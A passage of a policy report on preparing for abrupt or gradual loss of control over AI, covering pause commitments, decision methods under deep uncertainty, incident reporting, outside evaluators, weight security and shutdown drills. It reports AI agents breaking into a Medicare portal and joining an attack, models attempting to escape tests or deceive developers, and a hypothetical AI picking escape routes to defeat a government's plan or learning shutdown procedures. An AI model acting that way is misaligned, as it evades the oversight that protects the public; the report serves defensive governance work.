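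Such a promise would also be hard to verify because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that arms inspectors use. An inspector can count missiles, but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person or a program will choose its target, and a software update could change the answer overnight. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal AI arms control. In the meantime, countries could use confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without agreed limits on weapons. For example, each side could describe how an officer approves a strike and how long approval usually takes.

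So the 2026 statements are useful as a starting point for negotiations, but as commitments they lack an indicator, a verifier and a consequence.

### Why limits wear out

Kulveit and his co-authors propose limits on AI's influence but concede that these will mostly be stopgaps because they sacrifice value. The sacrifice grows as AI improves. For example, a hospital that reserves diagnosis for doctors gives up more accuracy, and a company that reserves decisions for managers gives up more speed.

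Suppose that a limit costs an organisation *g* in its first year, that this cost is multiplied by *a* every year, and that breaking the limit would cost a fixed *K* in fines and lost trust. The organisation has a financial reason to keep the limit for about

*t* = ln(*K* / *g*) / ln(*a*)

years. If the limit costs £1 million at first and doubles every year, a penalty of £10 million protects it for 3.3 years. Raising the penalty to £100 million adds only another 3.3 years. But if the cost of the limit grows by 10% a year, the original £10 million protects it for about 24 years.

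Choosing the right limits can matter more than enforcing them harshly. A ban on AI in all office work would soon become very expensive, but few organisations should lose much, even over time, by obeying a rule that only people may change election procedures or remove officials' power to overrule an AI system. Rules that bind every competitor also cost less to obey, since nobody loses customers to a rival that ignores them.

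A temporary limit can still be worth having. If it lasts five years, a government can use that time to train staff or develop better ways of checking AI, but it should not plan as if the limit will last thirty years.

### Outside checks, laws and automatic pauses

Outside verification stops a company from being the only judge of whether it has reached a threshold. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's, according to Johnson. This should help them notice problems before a report is written. But METR's experience with redactions shows that an evaluator can learn a great deal that it cannot make public, and none of these evaluators can trigger a pause. The obvious improvement is to have the evaluator's finding, rather than the company's, start the required action.

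A company cannot waive a rule that is set by law. Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI-driven self-improvement, and govern the pace of frontier development. Johnson reports that he would consider limits on computing power for AI research, but prefers pauses in training until a developer has adequate safeguards, because these reward companies for making their technology safer. He suggests that a federal standards centre could decide when a pause is warranted. Unlike an emergency order, such a law would take effect before anyone saw an imminent danger. It would also remove much of the objection that a company that slows down will lose ground to American rivals, though not the objection that it will lose ground to China. A law is more durable than a company policy but not permanent, because legislators can be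 lobbied to change it.

An automatic rule leaves less time for pressure to build. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a pause the default when staff cannot resolve an alert. Nolan reports that Anthropic has built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. These rules suit narrow events that call for a minor response, since a mistaken pause wastes only a few hours of computing. An automatic six-month halt would be much harder to sustain, because the company would have a strong incentive to adjust the indicator so that it never triggered the halt.

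*Coordinated Pausing* addresses the competitive problem by having companies pause together. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that company would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work as well. They would resume only after analysing the danger, putting safeguards in place and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The simplest version is voluntary and depends on public pressure, so it would probably fail for the same reason as Anthropic's pledge. A shared auditor or a legal duty would give it a better chance. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that one company cannot slow down without regulation, which is at least a reason for them to accept a legal duty to pause.

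For most thresholds, the best combination is probably a modest automatic action, an outside judge, and a public explanation from anyone who wants to continue. For example, a company that reached a threshold would have to stop expanding a model's permissions for two weeks while outside evaluators examined the model. Executives would have much weaker grounds for resisting this pause than an indefinite halt, and the evaluators' findings could justify extending it.

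### A register of kept and broken thresholds

Anthropic provides only two clear cases. It met its third level of safeguards in 2025, when doing so was manageable. Less than nine months before it announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, it removed the requirement to pause. This fits the view that companies keep easy commitments and revise burdensome ones, but two cases from one company cannot establish it.

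Governments have a longer record with limits on their own budgets. In a 2015 study of 11 EU countries, Wolf Heinrich Reuter found that governments complied with national fiscal rules in only about half of the years, but that the rules still moved budgets towards their targets. Thresholds for AI might also be missed often yet still influence behaviour. That would be acceptable for gradual loss of control, where a missed target can be corrected the following year, but much less so for a model that might escape.

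A public register could show which kinds of commitment hold under pressure. For every threshold, an independent body would record when the developer set it, every later change to its definition, when the company and outside evaluators each thought the level had been reached, and what the company then did. The register should also estimate what the company gave up by complying, because keeping a commitment is evidence that it holds under pressure only if the company had a reason to break it. For limits on delegation, the body would record each permission that an organisation added or removed and how many planted errors its reviewers caught. If companies kept commitments that had outside judges or legal force but dropped voluntary ones under similar pressure, governments would know what to require.

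The next evidence on whether such commitments hold could come in January 2027, when Anthropic will decide whether to extend its training delay. Amodei has said the company could wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Anthropic published beforehand which results would satisfy it, and let its embedded evaluators report whether it had achieved them, outsiders could tell whether it resumed training because it was ready or because its rivals were catching up.

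## Choosing a strategy when nobody can agree on the probabilities

Nobody can reliably say how likely abrupt or gradual loss of control is, because the experts surveyed in the *International AI Safety Report* disagree even about whether loss of control is plausible. A government that has to divide its budget between the two therefore can't start from their probabilities, as it normally would.

More data may not settle the disagreement soon. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same evidence often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Forecasts also depend on the question asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines to outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full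 automation of labour. Experts may keep disagreeing until events prove some of them wrong, which would be too late to start preparing.

Researchers call this deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists three things that people may not know or agree on. The first is how the system works, such as whether growing dependence on AI would make a sudden crisis harder to stop. The second is the probabilities, and the third is how to value the outcomes, such as how bad it would be for people to live comfortably but have no influence over their future.

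### Testing a plan against many futures

Robust Decision Making (RDM), which RAND developed around the turn of the millennium, is a method for choosing a plan without first agreeing on a forecast. It has four steps:

1. The people responsible for the decision agree on their goals, list the main uncertainties and propose one or more plans.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, and record how well each plan does.
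3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions in which a plan fails.
4. The decision-makers revise the plan to deal with those failures, or decide that the improvement isn't worth the cost. They then test the revised plan in the same way.

The aim is to find a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it is not the best in any of them.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used the method. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency wrote a 25-year plan to meet growing demand, mostly by using more groundwater and recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. Two years later, RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability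 to carry out the plan. In almost 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate, which the agency counted as a failure.

High costs mostly occurred when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced water imports more than expected. To prepare for that combination, the agency decided to review the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if the gap exceeded a preset level. It also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years. With these changes, the number of high-cost cases fell from 120 to 25.

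This impressive result describes the model's output, not what later happened to Californian water bills. It also doesn't mean that the revised plan has a 12.5% chance of failing, because nobody knew how likely each of the 200 cases was. The practical benefit was that people could support the plan without agreeing about the climate, and even some customers who doubted climate change accepted it.

### Act now, watch and switch

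Most of the improvement came from making the plan adaptive. Regular reviews alone, with the agency's initial actions unchanged, would have reduced the number of high-cost cases to about 30. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a method for designing such plans.

Planners start with an action that works under present conditions and determine when it would stop being good enough. They then map the actions that could replace it, including which ones would close off others. Next they choose signposts, which are the trends or events they will watch. For each signpost they set a trigger, the level at which they will switch actions. The trigger has to leave enough time to prepare the next action.

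A government might start by letting ministries delegate work to AI freely as long as their staff could take it back within a month. The signpost would be how long staff actually took to do this, and the trigger might be three weeks. A ministry that reached the trigger would move to stricter limits before it exceeded the one-month maximum. Company policies with precommitted thresholds are similar, but they usually plan one response to each threshold rather than a series of possible routes.

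### An invented example with three plans

The following invented numbers show how much harm three plans would avoid, on an arbitrary scale, if loss of control were abrupt and if it were gradual. All three plans cost the same.

| Plan | Harm avoided if abrupt | Harm avoided if gradual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis plan | 60 | 10 | 45 |
| Erosion plan | 15 | 55 | 45 |
| Mixed plan | 45 | 40 | 15 |

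Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best available plan would have achieved in that future. If loss of control turns out to be gradual, the crisis plan avoids 10 when the erosion plan would have avoided 55, so the crisis plan's regret is 45. A government could choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called minimax regret. In the example, it would choose the mixed plan. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policy.

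Probabilities lead to the same choice over a fairly wide range. Let *p* be the probability that loss of control is abrupt, given that it happens in one of these two ways. The expected harm avoided is:

- crisis plan: 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 50*p*
- erosion plan: 15*p* + 55(1 − *p*) = 55 − 40*p*
- mixed plan: 45*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 5*p*

The mixed plan does better than the erosion plan if *p* is above 1/3 and better than the crisis plan if *p* is below 2/3. So an adviser who believes *p* is 40% and one who believes it is 60% should both support the mixed plan, and they don't need to agree on *p* to do so.

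RAND used the same kind of reasoning when the US Congress debated federal terrorism insurance in 2007. Two government agencies had estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption would have reversed the conclusion. Asking what someone would have to believe to reject an option can therefore be more useful than asking for a best estimate.

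### When the mixed plan is spread too thin

Now suppose that dividing the money leaves both halves of the mixed plan too weak to work well, as critics of combined plans fear. The plan then avoids only 25 if loss of control is abrupt and 20 if it is gradual, and its regret is 35 in either future. That is still lower than 45, so a government following minimax regret would choose the mixed plan.

But no value of *p* makes it the best plan. Its expected result is 20 + 5*p*, which is never more than 25, while the better of the other two plans is always expected to avoid at least 35. The government would do better in both futures even by tossing a coin between the crisis plan and the erosion plan, which would avoid 37.5 on average if loss of control were abrupt and 32.5 if it were gradual.

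Minimax regret leads to this odd choice because it compares only the largest regret for each plan. It ignores the fact that the crisis and erosion plans each have no regret in one future. Those two plans each have an average regret of 22.5, compared with 35 for the thinned plan, so a government that minimised average regret would reject the thinned plan. The climate study also considers average regret as an alternative, but a simple average treats the two futures as equally likely, which reintroduces a probability that people may dispute.

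In the example, the original mixed plan can lose up to 7.5 points in each future from thinning and still be the best choice for some value of *p*. It can lose up to 30 before its largest regret exceeds that of the other plans. Between those limits, a government could feel safe with the plan because its regret is low, even though it isn't the best choice for any value of *p*. Before adopting a mixed plan, a government should find out how much each half of the plan would lose from sharing money and staff. This is probably easier to estimate than the probability of abrupt loss.

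### Is "good enough" a good rule?

RDM's supporters often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that does well enough across as many plausible futures, or probabilities, as possible. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) assess whether this rule is sensible and compare it to a voting method.

Their comparison treats each plausible probability as a voter. Under a rule Martin Starr proposed in 1966, each probability votes only for the plan with the best expected result. Under robust satisficing, each votes for every plan whose expected result is acceptable, as in approval voting.

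Starr's rule is vulnerable to vote-splitting. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is plausible, each plan in the original example is best for a third of the values, so the plans tie. Suppose the government then writes two slightly different versions of the mixed plan, one avoiding 46 and 39 and the other 44 and 41. Each version is best for about 17% of the values, and both lose to the crisis and erosion plans, which are best for about 33% each. The mixed approach loses only because the government listed it twice. Approval voting avoids this problem because a voter can support both versions.

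Robust satisficing can still lead to the thinned plan, depending on what counts as good enough. The table shows the share of *p* values for which each plan's expected result reaches a required level.

| Plan | Must avoid at least 20 | Must avoid at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis plan | 80% | 60% |
| Erosion plan | 88% | 63% |
| Thinned mixed plan | 100% | 0% |

The thinned plan is a reasonable choice if avoiding 20 is enough to prevent a permanent loss of control and anything beyond that is only a bonus, but it is useless if prevention requires avoiding 30. Robust satisficing therefore works best when the required level marks a real threshold, such as the point past which people could no longer recover, and it is a poor rule when somebody has chosen the level for convenience.

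Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed level to the regret measures that RDM analysts commonly use, because a plan's regret depends on which other plans are available. Suppose the original example also included an emergency worldwide halt that would avoid 100 if loss of control were abrupt but only 5 if it were gradual. The mixed plan's largest regret would rise from 15 to 55, while the crisis plan's would stay at 45 and the halt's would be 50. Adding the halt would therefore make a government that follows minimax regret switch from the mixed plan to the crisis plan, even though it would not choose the halt itself.

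RAND researchers have defended judging strategies by regret because decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight. That concern is reasonable for a water agency, but for catastrophes a fixed standard for acceptable outcomes seems better. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a climate disaster that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Permanently losing control of AI would be similar.

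Their more fundamental objection is that robust satisficing may depend on a hidden probability. To say that a plan is acceptable for 88% of the values of *p*, someone has to decide how much weight each value gets. Equal weights imply that abrupt and gradual loss are equally likely, since the average value is 1/2, even though they look neutral. At that probability the thinned plan avoids 22.5 and the other two avoid 35, so someone who chose the thinned plan after this count would be ignoring what their own weights implied.

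One possible reply is that the range of probabilities describes a vague state of belief, not a list of candidates with exactly one correct, so a weight on part of the range isn't a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and it doesn't help when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen. Analysts who report that a plan fails in 25 of 200 cases should therefore explain how they drew the cases and check whether a different sample would change the ranking.

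Regret and satisficing help find weaknesses and show where people can agree, but neither should settle the choice alone. A government that prefers a mixed plan should also be able to name a range of probabilities for which that plan is best, or explain why reaching some minimum level matters more than the average result.

### Precaution under the two kinds of risk

The precautionary principle is another way to act without precise probabilities. Roughly, a government following it would not choose a policy with a sufficient chance of very serious harm, even if the policy had large benefits. Under one strict version, the government compares plans only by their worst outcomes. In the example, it would choose the thinned mixed plan, which avoids at least 20 points, against 15 for the erosion plan and 10 for the crisis plan. Compared with choosing a specialised plan, the government would gain five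 or ten points in the worst case but give up 35 in the future that plan suited.

The principle has a further problem when harm comes from many decisions. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises it in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply in the journal *Philosophy of AI* to an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Their article starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what could prevent this. The "survival stories" they consider are technical limits on AI, a cultural decision to ban it, successful alignment, and safety measures that reliably stop dangerous systems. Vredenburgh objects that these stories fit decisive risks better than accumulative ones. For example, a technical limit that ruled out superintelligence would not stop ordinary AI systems from gradually making society more fragile.

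She also thinks that the precautionary principle gives different answers depending on whether a government judges decisions separately or together. Suppose a rule forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI deployment carries a 0.01% chance. A government that judged each deployment separately would approve all of them, and after 1,000 deployments the total chance of catastrophe would be about 9.5%. If it judged all 1,000 together, it would reject the programme.

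Judging decisions about AI separately favours going ahead, while judging them together favours caution. This conflict is easiest to see for gradual erosion, because the harm comes from many systems in combination. But Vredenburgh argues that it can also arise for abrupt loss, since each slightly more advanced model may add only a little to the chance of disaster. A government might look for a robust choice, meaning one that is right on either view, but there may be no such choice.

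She concludes that culture and politics will probably determine which view governments take, and the response to climate change makes her pessimistic. A government could partly avoid this by setting the scope before it considers any single deployment. It might cap the total risk from all deployments over ten years and count each new one against the cap. But nobody can measure a 0.01% contribution to the risk of catastrophe, so in practice the government would have to limit something it could count, such as the number of essential services that could not run for a month without AI.

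Vredenburgh also considers whether an accident might lead to a ban when careful reasoning does not. She finds this more plausible for decisive risks than for gradual ones, where an interconnected system may absorb shocks until just before it fails, as banks did when they could still borrow from each other while their reserves shrank. Society might get no useful warning from small AI accidents in such a system, so she recommends monitoring and stress tests. A regulator who deliberately allowed dangerous deployments in the hope of a helpful accident would also be using the victims as a means to an end.

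### Has anyone applied these methods to loss of control?

Nobody seems to have published a full robust decision making (RDM) analysis that tests competing strategies in a model of both abrupt and gradual loss of control.

The closest attempt is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which examines what a government would have to be able to do in many different AI crises. Loss of control is one of its four classes of threat. The paper varies each class along three dimensions so that it doesn't cover only the most familiar scenarios. For loss of control, these are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself.

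The team then rates government capabilities in each scenario on whether they are relevant, whether a government could use them without preparation, whether anything could replace them, how effective they would be and how much harm they might cause others. The government can apply whichever decision rule it prefers. It might look for measures that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or only for those that matter in the worst ones.

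Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis decisively, which mobilising institutions could do in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems could do in 32%. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so a government lacking any one of those 12 might fail.

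Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that these results are only illustrative. They did the ratings themselves, and rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, at most twice each. They also preferred scenarios with clear triggers or tangible harm, which favours abrupt loss of control. Their scenarios fit the fast "Take-off" world in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) better than its "Slow Burn" world. The method identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when it should invest or switch plans. It also relies on judgements about each measure and doesn't simulate what would happen next.

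Other work is less closely related. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues for RDM and proposes a registry in which companies and public agencies would record their planned responses to particular scenarios, but doesn't model those responses. *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests building a software model that several think tanks could share.

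RAND has the most experience with these methods, but its AI work has mostly used them in other ways. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes a general case for them at a time of rapid growth in human activity and its effects on the planet. The paper's published summary does not mention AI. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 12 participants imagined a good future with AI in 2045 and worked backwards to the policies that might lead there. The organisers deliberately excluded existential risk.

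A first full analysis could be fairly simple. It would need to model how fast AI improves, how quickly people lose unused skills, how long a dangerous system goes undetected, how much more harm a halt does as people come to depend on AI, and how much less effective each half of a mixed plan is with a smaller budget. Analysts could test the three plans under several thousand combinations of these assumptions. The estimates would be poor, but they might show that most of the assumptions hardly affect which plan is best, and that one or two deserve much more research.

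### Opponents who can read the plan

Rival states, AI companies and perhaps AI systems can see what a government has prepared for and change their behaviour, so preparing for one threat could make another more likely. A water agency that prepares for floods doesn't have this problem, because its preparations don't affect the chance of drought.

This affects the invented example, because the calculation assumed that *p* was the same whichever plan the government chose. Suppose a misaligned AI system knew the government's plan and could either try to escape control suddenly or accumulate influence slowly. It would choose the slow route against the crisis plan, leaving the government with 10, and the sudden route against the erosion plan, leaving it with 15. The thinned mixed plan would guarantee at least 20. So a plan that is never best when the probability is fixed can be best against an opponent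 who responds to it.

This is probably the strongest argument for a weak mixed plan, but it applies only if somebody or something is choosing between the two routes. Most gradual erosion would come from ordinary organisations trying to save money, and they would not plan around the government's emergency measures.

Game theory deals with responsive opponents more directly. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the international race and finds that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation. An RDM analysis could partly account for responsive opponents by having a separate team look for ways to defeat each plan before the next round of tests. RAND's crisis exercises could supply ideas for those tests. Rich Girven describes the exercises' platform as a way to test assumptions and find blind spots.

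Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, which may speed up its development. A published signpost could also change how companies behave if they took it as a target or learned to stay just below it.

### Triggers that come too late

The water agency could review its plan every five years because supply and demand changed slowly. AI may leave much less time. A trigger is useful only if

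*time from trigger to danger* > *time to measure* + *time to decide* + *time to act*

Suppose an indicator of dangerous capability doubles every six months, and measuring, deciding and acting together take two years. The indicator will double four times before the response is complete, so the trigger has to be at 1/16 of the dangerous level, or about 6%. If the indicator doubled only every two years, the trigger could be at 50%. Many people would dismiss a warning at 6% as a false alarm, but the government would have to act anyway.

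A government can reduce the problem by responding faster. Sarma and colleagues think that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time. Some measures need years of legislative and administrative work, so officials have to start on them before any trigger is reached. Even then, many preparations would not be ready under the shortest timelines that experts consider credible.

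Sarma and colleagues suggest observable triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying automatic responses to these indicators. AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. This is good evidence that milestones alone don't get governments to act, but weaker evidence against committing to a response in advance, because nobody had attached a required action to most of those milestones.

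Leaving the level vague is also risky. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know exactly where the dangerous threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. Governments won't know exactly where control of AI becomes unrecoverable either, so they may do better to agree on a definite, somewhat arbitrary trigger than to keep looking for the true one.

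### Futures nobody listed

A plan can pass thousands of tests and still fail in a future that the analysts never considered. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Britain's risk register, where an influenza pandemic ranked first from 2008 to 2020. Britain had not prepared for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national emergency planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities officials thought the country needed.

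More computing power lets analysts test more futures, but it doesn't correct for what their model leaves out. An early robust decision making (RDM) study, described by Mogensen and Thorstad, tested climate taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures, all generated by varying the settings of one model. If a model of AI's effects on society has no way for institutions to stop needing people, it will never produce gradual disempowerment, however many times it is run. A model that leaves out resistance from workers or voters may exaggerate how far human control would erode. Analysts should therefore use several models built by people who disagree about how control could be lost.

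They could also invite outsiders to propose futures that would break the preferred plan, and record how many do. If the first 20 proposals reveal six new ways the plan could fail, the list of futures is too short. If the next 50 reveal none, the government can be somewhat more confident in the plan, though it should ask again whenever AI gains an important new ability.

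## Which investments hold up under either picture

Some investments would help in many cases of lost control over AI, even though nobody can list every way it might happen. Stix and colleagues think society will very likely face such a threat at some point, which is a reason to start investing before knowing what form it will take. A government should ask what each investment would do in an abrupt loss of control and in a gradual one, when it would fail, and what it would cost or make worse.

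The best investment is probably staff and institutions that can work without AI, because they slow a gradual loss of control and make an emergency shutdown less damaging. Incident reporting, outside access and shutdown drills can help with both problems if governments design them to. Secure model weights and emergency supplies help mainly with an abrupt loss. Emergency powers help in a crisis, but they can make a gradual loss worse.

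### Reporting incidents, even harmless ones

An incident report can warn other companies and governments while they still have time to act. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger that the company took months to tell them.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline of the breach, which happened on 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox that the responsible agency checked once a day. The agency read the email the next day and told Australia's cyber intelligence service four days later, but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare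 breach* (2026) also describes delays within the Australian government.

OpenAI noticed nothing for about the first 58 of the 84 days between the breach and the email. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery would have brought the news only about 11 days sooner. So a reporting rule does little if nobody detects the incident, or if whoever receives the report isn't ready to respond.

Incident reporting can also fail if the law defines an incident too narrowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in several laws. California's SB 53 mostly covers events that have already caused death, injury or other serious harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that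 a state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". A month later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, 2026).

Sidhu and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries systematically track near misses, events that could easily have caused harm but didn't. No widely used system does this for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Reports should come from people as well as software. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents.

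Incident reporting is less useful against gradual erosion, because a ministry can lose its skills without having an incident. It would help more if institutions also had to report when their fallbacks fail. Suppose a hospital's AI scheduling system breaks for a day, and the hospital cancels operations because nobody can schedule them by hand. A hundred such reports would be good evidence of dependence, even if no patient came to harm.

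The main difficulty is that companies have reasons to hide embarrassing events. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to separate reporting from legal liability and have an independent body investigate, as is done in aviation. A government could protect the report from use in court while holding the company liable for any harm. California instead relies on secrecy. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot request the incident reports, and that the versions legislators receive may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

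*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American experts whether 11 kinds of measure were desirable and feasible. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks as one of the two most promising, and mandatory audits as among the least promising. But they answered in early 2025, well before agents broke into other organisations' systems. Since the survey, California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting rules for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the think tank AEI.

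### Outsiders inside the companies

The most dangerous model may be unreleased, and an outside evaluator with access to it could notice a threat that the company had missed or played down. Access also helps against gradual loss of control, at least in AI research. For example, METR relied on internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Outside access is much less useful when the company decides what outsiders may examine. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore learned that around 1,200 agents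 had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack, but learned much less about the managers who let the tests continue.

A legal right of access would be better than an invitation. Large developers must already send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The companies write these summaries themselves, so somebody still has to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

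Every outsider with access is also another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. Companies can limit this risk by having evaluators work on company computers, without giving them a copy of the weights.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments strengthen the protection of model weights. If control were lost abruptly, this protection could determine whether a developer's shutdown stops the model or only one copy of it.

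The size of the weights helps defenders. Copying a model as large as Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit connection. If the developer capped all outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights at one megabit per second, copying them would take about 144 days. Even slow monitoring should detect the copying in that time. A cap is easier to impose on research systems than on those that serve many customers, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

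Weight security does almost nothing to prevent gradual loss of control, since a ministry can become just as dependent on a well-protected model. It also fails if the developer publishes the weights or a rival builds an equally capable model. Nor does it stop a model from doing damage while running on its developer's computers, as OpenAI's agents did. Its main side effect is that it keeps the strongest systems in a few companies' hands and makes them harder for independent researchers to study.

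### Shutdown drills that include customers

Rehearsals show whether a developer can find and stop every copy of a model, which is valuable in any abrupt loss of control that begins in a data centre. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that operators need to be able to act against only the AI that is misbehaving. The design of a shared data centre makes it hard to tell which tenant's AI that is, so an operator may have to switch off every tenant's systems.

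Jackson also wants state and local officials to check their legal powers beforehand. Firefighters clearly have the authority to cut power to a burning building, but it is much less clear who may disconnect a data centre when an AI agent running there is disrupting the local water supply. Without an answer, officials would have to negotiate with several companies while the damage spread.

A drill can also help against gradual erosion if customers take part. Suppose a drill cuts off 30 hospitals from an AI service for four hours, and six have to turn patients away. If nine have to do so in the same drill a year later, the health ministry learns that dependence is growing. A drill that involved only the developer's engineers would not show this.

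Drills help little if the real system has already spread beyond the developer's reach. They also interrupt services, and a badly planned one could hurt someone. An AI system that can read the company's messages might learn the shutdown procedure, so responders should keep some of their plans offline.

### People who can still do the work

Jackson recommends that operators of power, water and communications systems keep ways of running them without AI, such as manual controls or older software. Emergency services need other ways to communicate if AI takes down their usual network. He also suggests that individuals keep some money in an account their AI agents can't reach.

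Such fallbacks keep essential services running during an abrupt loss of control. They also directly counter gradual erosion, because people who practise a task can take it back from AI. Chin and colleagues think recovery is possible only if systems at every relevant level can absorb failures, reset and rebuild. A tax office that trains its own inspectors could therefore still fail if the company that runs its records depends on AI.

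The obvious cost is money. Suppose a benefits agency needed 1,000 caseworkers before it adopted AI and needs 200 now. At £50,000 a year each, keeping the other 800 would cost £40 million a year. But in an emergency the agency might need to process only urgent claims, say 30% of the total. That would take 300 caseworkers, and the 100 more than it needs now would cost £5 million a year.

The agency would have to make sure all 300 practised regularly. It would also have to defend their jobs at every budget review, since dismissing them would save money immediately and the emergency may never come. A law requiring a minimum level of service without AI would probably protect them better than an annual promise.

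### Gruetzemacher's two kinds of resilience

Gruetzemacher divides resilience into two kinds, according to what society has to withstand. One aims to prevent situations in which people could never regain control, and the other to make emergency containment survivable.

For the first, he wants experts to list the conditions that would make recovery impossible, and then use security engineering to rule them out. Robots, for instance, might need regular cryptographic permission from systems that humans control, with a check built into the hardware so that software could not override it. Large power stations might have a physical emergency shutdown that no cyberattack could disable, and restarting them might require two people on site. He would also monitor equipment for making dangerous pathogens, since many takeover scenarios involve such a pathogen.

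The second kind of resilience consists mainly of food, medicines, backup power and plans for keeping a government running. Some containment measures, such as the internet shutdown Vermeer examined, could do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings.

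He expects leaders to order drastic containment more readily if they know its damage would be bearable. As dependence on AI grows, a minister needs stronger evidence before ordering a halt, but resilience reduces the evidence needed. If supplies and manual procedures cut the cost of a shutdown from £20 billion to £4 billion, a minister who compared expected costs could order one at a fifth of the probability of danger previously required. Each shutdown ordered on a false alarm would also cost £16 billion less.

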